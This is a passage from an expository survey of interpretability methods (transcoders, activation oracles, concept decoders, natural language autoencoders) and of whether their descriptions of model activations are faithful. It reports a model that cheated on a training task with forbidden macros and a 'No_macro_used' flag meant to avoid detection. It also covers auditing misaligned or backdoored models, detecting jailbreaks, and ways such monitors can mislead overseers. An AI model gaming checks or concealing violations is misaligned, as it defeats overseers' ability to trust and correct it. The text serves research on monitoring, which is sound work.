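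A feature can help describe what the activations contain even if it is not part of the mechanism. For about three-quarters of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself, while almost no single neuron did. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model by keeping only an MLP's most active neurons and fitting a simple linear correction to their output. It matched the original's output probabilities more closely than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. So some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct makes little difference to what the model does.

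### Can an imperfect copy explain?

Rudin concludes from cases such as COMPAS that people should not use surrogates to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Rudin argues that no explanation can match the original perfectly, because one that did would equal the original and make it unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, people can't trust it in any particular case. Rudin recommends using models people can understand directly. For example, three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information.

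Much of this applies to transcoders. The replacement model frequently disagrees with the original, and the local version matches it exactly only because researchers add error terms that nobody can interpret. But Rudin's argument about trust assumes that people can't tell which explanations are wrong. ProPublica lacked full access to COMPAS, whereas researchers who have full access to a model can test a particular explanation on the model itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas and California.

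Rudin's alternative is also less practical for language models. The evidence that simple models do as well comes mainly from structured data with meaningful variables, such as criminal records, and nobody has rules that can do what Claude does. Researchers have trained language models with very few connections in the hope that people could follow them. These more readable models reduce the problem of faithfulness but don't remove it, because researchers still usually extract a small circuit for each task, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warns that choosing circuits only for their small size and good performance may produce misleading explanations.

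In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2022) defends surrogates against the objection that they produce rationalisations, meaning plausible stories that aren't the model's real reasons. He replies that methods such as LIME work like idealised models in science, which help people understand a system even though they misrepresent some of its features. The ideal gas law, for instance, ignores the forces between molecules. A surrogate can therefore be useful without matching the original perfectly or using a similar algorithm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, similarly argues against Rudin that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations.

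Fixing the attention patterns is a reasonable idealisation in the Dallas example, where the interesting question is how Claude gets from a city to a state to a capital. In the multiple-choice example, the same idealisation removes what researchers wanted to explain. The lookup table is worse because, although it would be enough for someone who only wants to know which inputs lead to which answer, it would mislead someone who asks whether the network computes any steps in between. Fleisher's defence therefore works for only some questions about a surrogate.

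Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, for example at high pressure. Researchers know some warning signs for transcoders, such as large error terms, but a surrogate can skip one of the target's steps without producing any error. Until researchers can say in advance where a transcoder is reliable, they have to check each important explanation by intervening on the target.

Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model with a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied to learn about people. In both cases, researchers work on a convenient substitute and rely on its similarity to the real target. They often question that similarity but seldom test it. The comparison is fair when someone reads an attribution graph and does no further testing.

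Mice and people inherited many mechanisms from common ancestors, which gives biologists a reason to expect similarities they haven't yet measured. Researchers have less reason to expect such similarities between a transcoder and its target. The transcoder fits closely because they trained it to, and Olah's example shows that the training can reward a different mechanism. But the comparison with mice understates how easily researchers can check a transcoder against the original model. Šekrst and Geld write as if matching outputs were the standard for a faithful transcoder, but Ameisen and colleagues explicitly deny that a match is enough, and they compare how the surrogate and the original respond to the same changes. Biologists can rarely repeat a mouse experiment on a person, whereas researchers who find a mechanism in a transcoder can usually try the same change on the original model within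 minutes.

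## How do networks put another network's activations into words?

A transcoder breaks a model's computation into features, but someone still has to study the inputs that activate a feature before labeling it "Texas". Activation readers use language models to do this work. The first automatic methods described one neuron at a time. Newer ones describe a whole activation, which may contain thousands of numbers, in a few sentences or answer questions about it.

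Nobody has a set of correct descriptions for training a network to describe another network's activations. Researchers therefore score a description by what another network can predict from it, or train the describing network on questions whose answers they already know from other sources.

### One neuron at a time

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. Their method has three steps:

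1. GPT-4 reads pieces of text along with a neuron's activity on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 then gets the description and some text without the neuron's activity, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity, usually by correlation, and the match is the description's score.

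EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a passage of 100 tokens contains "stop" four times, three of them after one of those words. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it scores 0.86, measured as the correlation between its predictions and the feature's real activity. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and scores 0.81 if it misses one of the three cases. EleutherAI therefore considers the score biased towards descriptions that cover everything that activates a feature, even if they also cover things that don't. The score also depends on the text used, and the broad description would score only 0.38 on 1,000 tokens where 3 out of 20 uses of "stop" activate the feature.

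Bills and colleagues described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary, just over 1,000 descriptions, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Most of the neurons with good scores were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

The score also measures only how well a description predicts when a neuron activates, not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. OpenAI warns that even high-scoring descriptions could fail on unfamiliar text, because they are "simply describing a correlation". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates and little causal effect.

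### Asking questions about a whole activation

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers before its first layer. Researchers can take a second model, the reader, and replace one of its lists with an activation from the target model. The two have the same length if the reader is a copy of the target. Researchers can then ask the reader about the activation in English. They first tried this with copies that had no extra training for the task. These were unreliable because an activation from a middle layer is quite unlike the numbers that the first layer normally receives.

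Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) solve this by training the copy, using a method called *LatentQA* that first appeared in 2024. For example, they tell the target to be a pirate and ask it what colour the sky is, and it replies "It be blue, matey". Another language model writes the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". The copy receives the question and the target's activations, and learns to produce the answer. Pan and colleagues built 16,732 examples like this.

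They often withheld the instruction's activations from the reader, because it could have found the word "pirate" there. The activations from the question about the sky still contain traces of the instruction, since attention carries information forward from earlier tokens.

In one test, a hidden instruction told the target to pretend to be one of 25 scientists. The reader got only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 read the whole conversation. The reader picked the right scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4. In an easier test that mixed scientists with fictional characters and politicians, its lead was only 2.7 points. One conversation fitted both Claude Shannon and Alan Turing, because both had worked on codes, but the reader correctly picked Shannon. GPT-4 might have done just as well if it had seen the hidden instruction, so the result is evidence about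 the value of activations, not about how well either model reasons.

### Activation oracles

*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists generalisation as one of LatentQA's remaining challenges. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to improve it with more varied training. An activation oracle is also a copy of the target with some extra trainable weights. Its prompt gives the layer the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

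The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, the researchers then add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so if h is (3, 4), ‖h‖ is 5. If v is (0, 2), the formula adds (0, 5) to h, which gives (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 200), because the formula keeps the direction of the target's activation and discards its length. This lets the oracle accept activations of very different lengths, including differences between two activations.

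The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target's instructions, from the LatentQA data
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- requests for the words that came just before or just after the activations, which need no labels and so can come from any text

Training minimises cross-entropy loss on the answers, which come from the text or from the researchers' knowledge of the prompt, because nobody knows what the activations represent. For instance, when the oracle is trained to classify statements as true or false, the label records whether the statement is true, even though the target may have computed the wrong answer. Training therefore rewards the oracle for using the activations to give correct answers about the world, which usually but not always match what the target has computed.

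More varied examples did improve performance on most tests. Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples but devoted 60% of them to predicting nearby words, so the gain came despite fewer questions with labelled answers. Performance improved again when they used all one million examples.

### Secret words and fine-tuned models

Karvonen and colleagues then tested an oracle on 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had fine-tuned to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. When asked directly for the word, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It can't have copied the word from the prompt, because the word was stored in the model's weights and didn't appear in the text.

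The advantage was smaller when a model had to decode and follow a hidden instruction. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but ordinary prompting worked better than either. Overall, the oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks.

The fourth of these tasks was to work out how fine-tuning had changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They gave a fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless prompt and subtracted one activation from the other:

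v = activation of fine-tuned model − activation of original model

Researchers gave the oracle this difference and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. Another language model, acting as an auditor, used the answer to guess what the fine-tuning had done. The auditor scored about 2 out of 5 on average, the same as when it used a specialised method that researchers had to tune for the task.

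Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, describes this as uncovering misalignment, which is generous. A score of 2 means the agent found the topic of the fine-tuning, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its topic, so higher scores may not have been possible, and the test provides little evidence about whether an oracle can recognise misalignment.

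Another experiment shows that an oracle's failures are hard to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from 5% without training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The open models themselves could answer over 80% of such questions, but they did no better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. The activations may therefore not have held the facts in any stable form. The oracle may also have missed facts that were there.

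### A short list of concepts

An oracle's answer gives no indication of which part of the activation led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make this easier to trace by restricting what the reader gets. At each token, an encoder compares the target's activation a with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps the 16 strongest:

active concepts = Top16(Wa + b)

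W and b are learned weights and constants. A decoder, also a copy of the target with some extra weights, gets these concepts and a question but never the original activation. The encoder doesn't get the question, so it can't select concepts to support a particular answer and has to find ones that are useful in general.

Most of the training requires no questions at all. Huang and colleagues cut web text into passages of 48 tokens and divide each into three equal parts. The target reads the first two parts, and the encoder compresses its activations from the second. The decoder then has to predict the third part, one token at a time:

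loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens of the third part, concepts)

They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its users, such as whether a user is married.

The third part comes from the web page, not from the target. Most of the training therefore rewards information about what comes next on the page, although Huang and colleagues describe their aim as predicting the target's behaviour. The target's activations contain this information because the target also predicts the page's text. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the target's own predictions, which worked slightly worse.

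The researchers tested the decoder on questions about users' age and gender, which they had left out of its training. It did about as well as a LatentQA reader with access to the whole activation, provided the encoder had trained on at least 36 million tokens.

They also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. When the prompt presented the harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the danger half the time. LatentQA and several ways of asking the target itself each did so less than 30% of the time. But on the most complicated type of jailbreak, the decoder did more than three times as well when the researchers removed the encoder and gave the decoder the full activations, because the 16 concepts had left out important information.

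In a third test, users asked the target for a very large prime number and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked how it had found the number, the target tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder and LatentQA were much more likely to reveal the shortcut, and the decoder again did best without the bottleneck.

Because the list is short, people can check it. The target's refusals of harmful requests usually mentioned users' safety, but the decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the strongest concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. Huang and colleagues regard this as independent evidence that legal concerns are present in the model's representations, because the descriptions came from a separate procedure. But the description also covers punctuation and references to future events.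 And since the decoder works only from the concepts, its agreement with them helps show where its answer came from but doesn't show why the target refused.

A second case has better support. The target often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked what the target was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates in the same model. This shows that something to do with dates contributes to the mistake, which the list of concepts alone couldn't have shown.

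### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions entirely. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, the compressed form is English text. It has two parts, both copied from the target:

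- The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. It consists of the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from, followed by a learned linear mapping.

If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, the loss is

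loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE). They scale all activations to a length of 1, so the squared error between two activations is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. The reward is the negative of this error, so it runs from 0 for a perfect reconstruction, through −2 for one at a right angle, to −4 for one in the opposite direction (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). If always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5, an FVE of 0.7 means an average error of 0.15, or an average cosine of 0.925. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that this score ignores the length of the original activation.

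Training has two stages. In the first, called the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would be thinking about at that point. For a passage on Korean history that stopped at "Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing. They then trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to turn the summaries back into activations. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

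At this point the verbaliser is imitating one model's guesses about another's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their request to Claude "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

The second stage improves the reconstruction. The verbaliser chooses words one at a time, so the researchers can't trace the error back through the text to its weights in the usual way. They use reinforcement learning instead, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. In the version for open models, each step works as follows:

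1. The verbaliser writes several different descriptions of the same activation.
2. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one.
3. Each description gets a reward of −‖h − AR(z)‖².
4. Training makes descriptions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. The reconstructor's weights change too, so that it makes smaller errors on these descriptions.

For example, if four descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average error is 0.2. The verbaliser becomes more likely to write descriptions like the last one and less likely to write descriptions like the first.

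The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training continues. For one open model with 27 billion weights, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

### Keeping the text readable

Nothing in the reconstruction loss requires the description to make sense. The two networks could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the warm start the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start gives them ordinary English to begin with, and a penalty discourages them from drifting away from it:

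training objective = average reward − β × KL(verbaliser now, verbaliser after the warm start)

Šekrst and Geld explain that KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbaliser's probabilities for the next token have moved since the warm start. If a token's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, choosing it contributes log(0.5/0.05), or about 2.3. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, set it to 0.01 when they trained NLAs for the small open model Qwen3-8B.

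This keeps the text close to its original style but doesn't make it true, since a fluent false sentence can be as probable as a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. The writing still got steadily worse during training.

### Changing a rhyme by editing a description

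Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had already found that an older Claude model represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. Opus 4.6 seems to do the same, because the NLA's description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times before Claude had written the word.

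The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then added this difference to Claude's activation at the line break and nowhere else:

new activation = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The constant α sets how far they move the activation. Suppose an activation has only three numbers, for "rabbit", "mouse" and everything else. The original description gives the reconstruction (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the edited one gives (0, 0.6, 0.8), so Δ is (−0.6, 0.6, 0). If Claude's activation is also (0.6, 0, 0.8) and α is 0.5, the new activation is about (0.25, 0.35, 0.8). "Mouse" is now stronger than "rabbit", and the third number is unchanged because it is the same in both reconstructions. Errors that both reconstructions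 share cancel in the same way.

When α was 0.5 or higher, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that Claude's activity at the line break affects a word it writes much later, but weaker evidence that the verbaliser read the plan correctly. Even if the verbaliser had only guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme, the same edit would have produced much the same Δ and could have had the same effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced Claude's activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, but this didn't change the rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. So the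 NLA for Opus 4.6 may have been reading the wrong layer, or its reconstruction may have lacked something Claude needs.

A second experiment partly answers another objection, that adding a "mouse" direction simply makes Claude more likely to write "mouse". The researchers asked for an odd number but included a formula in Claude's instructions that rewarded even ones, and Claude nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, which changed the reason for the answer without stating the answer itself. Steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common, and was more effective than a random push. But Claude's behaviour on this prompt was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

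### Replies in the wrong language

The most useful NLA result so far came from investigating why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, Claude replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" was probably not the cause, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

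Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such conversations, in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before Claude used it and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The low rate of other mentions matters because an NLA that often mentioned foreign languages at random would sometimes have been right by luck.

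The descriptions suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's "real" language was not English. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, which could teach a model to look for tiny signs of a user's native language and answer in it. They searched the training data and found such examples.

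The search tested the hypothesis without relying on the NLA, which makes this case more convincing than a plausible description alone. It also explains how the habit arose, which a list of the features active during one reply couldn't do. The remaining step would be to train a model without the faulty examples and see whether the problem disappears.

### What each kind of training rewards

The language-switching case also shows the main advantage of an NLA over an activation oracle. An oracle has no reconstruction loss, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that the question selects what information an oracle gives about an activation. Nobody would have thought to ask whether Claude believed that a user writing in English was really Russian, and if someone had, the question would have suggested an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight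 to information that appears in an NLA's explanation unprompted.

Oracles are better when the overseer knows what to ask, but their training rewards a correct answer regardless of how the oracle reaches it. Anthropic gives the example of a model whose activations encode several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion itself. An oracle that has learned to predict users' nationalities might combine these clues and answer "Irish", which would be true of the user but would misreport what the model had encoded.

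Reconstruction has a different bias, toward whatever accounts for the most variance. Suppose that 99% of the variance in a model's activations depends on the topic of a conversation and the other 1% on whether the model is about to refuse, and that the two are unrelated. A description that gives only the topic can reach an FVE of 0.99, while one that gives only the coming refusal can't exceed 0.01. An overseer would probably prefer the second. Training rewards a predictive concept decoder more for keeping the refusal, since it affects the next words, but less for keeping anything that affects the text only later or not at all.

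Bazzani and Mossing found signs of this bias in practice. They asked Qwen3-8B which period passages from old books came from, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations. Qwen usually did better with the descriptions, so the NLA had brought out information in Qwen's activations that Qwen couldn't report when asked. Scores on every test improved early in training. After the first 100 of 500 rounds, however, the descriptions became less informative about the historical period and about how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the descriptions had lost details useful to an auditor as they gained ones that helped reconstruction.

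One such detail is the text itself. An activation depends heavily on the last few words the model has read, so quoting them is an easy way to help the reconstructor. Bazzani and Mossing trained one NLA on activations from 12 consecutive tokens, and its descriptions contained runs of 11 copied tokens on average. As a baseline, they trained a reconstructor that got the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA. Most of the NLA's score could have come from information anyone can read in the transcript, though the copying didn't seem to make the NLA worse at the auditing tests.

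None of these training signals measures whether a description correctly predicts the effect of changing the target. Researchers changed the target only after training, as in the rhyme experiment. But Li and colleagues have trained models to predict what happens when someone copies an activation from one input into another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose adding this task to the training of future activation readers. An activation reader would then not be rewarded for reporting information that is present in an activation but has no effect on the result.

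## Are verbal descriptions of a model's activations true?

The descriptions an overseer most needs from an activation reader are the hardest to check. An overseer can check a description that says a conversation is about Korean history by reading the transcript. A description that says the model plans to deceive its user is harder to check, because it is about the model's processing and the transcript may contain no trace of the plan.

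Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in their 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the system may represent internally that the diamond is gone and also correctly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond. People would like to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal activity, but they can only train it on cases where they already know the answer.

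Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the information in the system's activations into English, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. As long as people's beliefs about the training cases are correct, both reporters give the same answers. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people, which is when people need the reporter. This is another case of underdetermination, and more training examples of the same kind don't resolve it.

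Activation oracles face this problem because researchers can train them only on questions whose answers are already known. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) partly avoid it, since nobody supplies the answers after the warm start. But this raises the question of whether a description has to be true to allow a good reconstruction.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. They imagine an NLA describing an activation as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild it. The second part characterises the activation, meaning it describes what the activation does.

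If the second part adds nothing to the reconstruction, deleting it leaves the score unchanged. It could also be replaced with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The description affects the score only through the rebuilt activation, so a false claim that produced the same reconstruction as the true one would score just as well. Intervening on the activation could distinguish the two claims, because they imply different effects on the model's behavior.

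The rhyme and reward experiments seem to count against this argument, since editing an NLA's description changed what Claude did. Šekrst and Geld reply that this evidence came from steering Claude and watching its answers, not from the reconstruction score. They add that the reward experiment doesn't show what kind of state the activation is. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised", they may have altered a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain answers, and Claude could have responded the same way in each case.

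Their distinction is less sharp in practice than in their example. If a model has stored a plan to rhyme with "rabbit", the plan is part of the activation, so describing the plan helps to identify the activation. Scoring by reconstruction therefore gives some credit to a true claim about what the model is doing. But the credit still depends on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and a high score doesn't prove a claim about the activation's role.

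This matters partly because people may learn about the method from public announcements. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. The model used a macro although its instructions forbade macros, and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". According to the announcement, NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". The behaviour is suspicious on its own, but the account of what Claude was thinking comes from the NLA. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads such an announcement will treat a description as testimony, or treat the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

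### The same score with different words

Kevin Denamganaï proves a more general result in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Let AV be the verbaliser, AR the reconstructor and h an activation. Let σ be any rule that exchanges texts one for one, and let σ⁻¹ be the rule that undoes it. For example, σ might swap the words "help" and "deceive" wherever they occur.

Now change both halves of the NLA. The new verbaliser writes what the old one would have written and then applies σ. The new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ to whatever it reads and then works as before. The rebuilt activation is

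AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The two rules cancel, so each activation has the same reconstruction as before, and an NLA with an FVE of 0.7 still has an FVE of 0.7. But a person now reads that the model plans to help the user when the old description would have mentioned a plan to deceive.

The second half of the proof shows that someone who takes the new descriptions at face value does exactly as well as someone who reads the old descriptions while confusing "help" with "deceive". How much a reader learns therefore depends on whether the reader and the NLA use words the same way, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a person can learn the truth from the descriptions.

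The proof doesn't show that training produces such an NLA, and Denamganaï accepts that reconstruction and readability may go together in the NLAs people actually train. The penalty for drifting from the warm start also discourages a swap. But then the words keep their meanings because of the warm start, which consists of Claude's guesses.

### What happens when the first guesses are wrong

Denamganaï describes an experiment that tested how much those guesses matter. Researchers trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one on ordinary guesses and the other on deliberately implausible ones. After reinforcement learning, their reconstruction scores were almost the same (an FVE of 0.70 for the first and 0.68 for the second), but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

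Reinforcement learning raised the second NLA's share of plausible claims from 0.08% to 0.7% but lowered the first's from 21% to 7.6%. These percentages come from one small target model and depend on a language model's judgment, which nobody checked in this experiment. Even so, the comparison between the two NLAs is hard to explain if good reconstruction requires true claims. A few accurate details may have been enough for good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing's baseline used only the last few words of the text, and a description can include those while getting everything else wrong.

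The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes fewer mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on ordinary text, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the text. Haiku found that the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about named people or things, and 24% of claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage about Korean historical records but mentioned a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Most false claims were similarly related to the text. Haiku sometimes made mistakes when checking the claims.

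The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while reconstruction improved. This is a little surprising, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which might lead training to favour true claims. However, the difference was noisy, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld point out that one would expect this order if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues analysed only claims about the text, so their results provide no direct evidence on how often an NLA is wrong about what the model is doing.

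### Testing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto took descriptions from a publicly available NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative, and calculated

dependence on a claim = score with the original claim − score with the false one

The score measures how similar the rebuilt activations are to the real ones, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original descriptions averaged 0.84. But when Dingeto made 1,517 specific claims false, only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. For the other 98%, inventing the detail would have barely lowered the NLA's score.

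The figure of 2% is probably too low, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control test with topics known to be in the activations, a similar procedure detected the topic only 28% of the time. Dingeto puts more weight on the finding that linear probes recovered specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as they recovered the gist. Much of the detail may be missing from the activation, in which case the verbaliser has to leave it out or make it up.

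In a second setting, the detail was there but the NLA expressed it in a private code. Dingeto trained small models on artificial stories and sales listings generated from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on some false words. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained with that verbaliser, the share of these words that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while the true claims still affected it. So the drift in meaning that Denamganaï's proof allows can arise in ordinary training, at least in toy models. The paraphrasing and translation tests gave little sign of it in Claude's NLAs.

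### Whose knowledge is it?

A description can also be true of the world but false of the target model. The network that writes the description, the reader, is a language model and may fill gaps with its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) first examined the tests that earlier researchers had used. In one, the target reads a text that mentions a country, and the reader has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text.

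With Llama 3.1 8B, the copy and a LatentQA reader both averaged 64% correct across six kinds of question. With Ministral 8B, the copy scored 68% and the reader 61%. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that the reader found anything in the activations beyond the text. The researchers also trained a network to rebuild the text from the activations, and a model that read the rebuilt text did about as well as the LatentQA reader on most of the questions. A reader might likewise recover the text internally and then answer from its own memory.

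The researchers then tested which model's knowledge the answers contained by creating cases where the two models knew different things. When the describing model knew something the target didn't, it often answered from its own knowledge. An overseer who used such a model to check whether a target knows how to make a dangerous chemical could get a confident yes when only the describing model knows.

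Readers sometimes report more than their own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle found some secret words that only the altered copies of Gemma had learned. A test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is more ambiguous. They used NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the networks that score answers during training. Its training had included a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. An AI agent using an NLA worked out what caused the model's odd behaviour, even without access to the training data.

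The NLA was trained only on general text, but its verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the fictional study. The verbaliser could therefore have recalled the study without finding it in the activation. Evidence against this comes from NLAs for a later layer, which mentioned the model's particular biases but not reward models. Earlier researchers had also found no reward-model features at later layers. If the verbaliser were only recalling the study, we would expect it to mention reward models at the later layer too.

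The wording of a question can also change an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from Claude and found that simple rewording moved their test scores by about 10% in either direction. Asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" could give a different result from asking whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. These oracles had learned from a single, narrow set of questions, and better training may help.

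Readers may also have blind spots that no wording would fix. A model with a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off, may be unable to name the trigger even when other methods can detect the trigger in its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an NLA would find such information. If the NLA missed it, its description would look as fluent and complete as usual.

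### Choosing between true and false accounts

False details might not matter much if a reader could still use the description to tell what is true. Denamganaï tested this by having a language model write a short, true account of one aspect of a conversation, such as its topic or what the user asked for, and then up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. For example, one true account mentioned a "reality-shifting" adventure, and a false version mentioned a "time-traveling" adventure. A second language model, the judge, read an NLA's description of a single activation from near the end of the conversation and chose the account that best fitted it.

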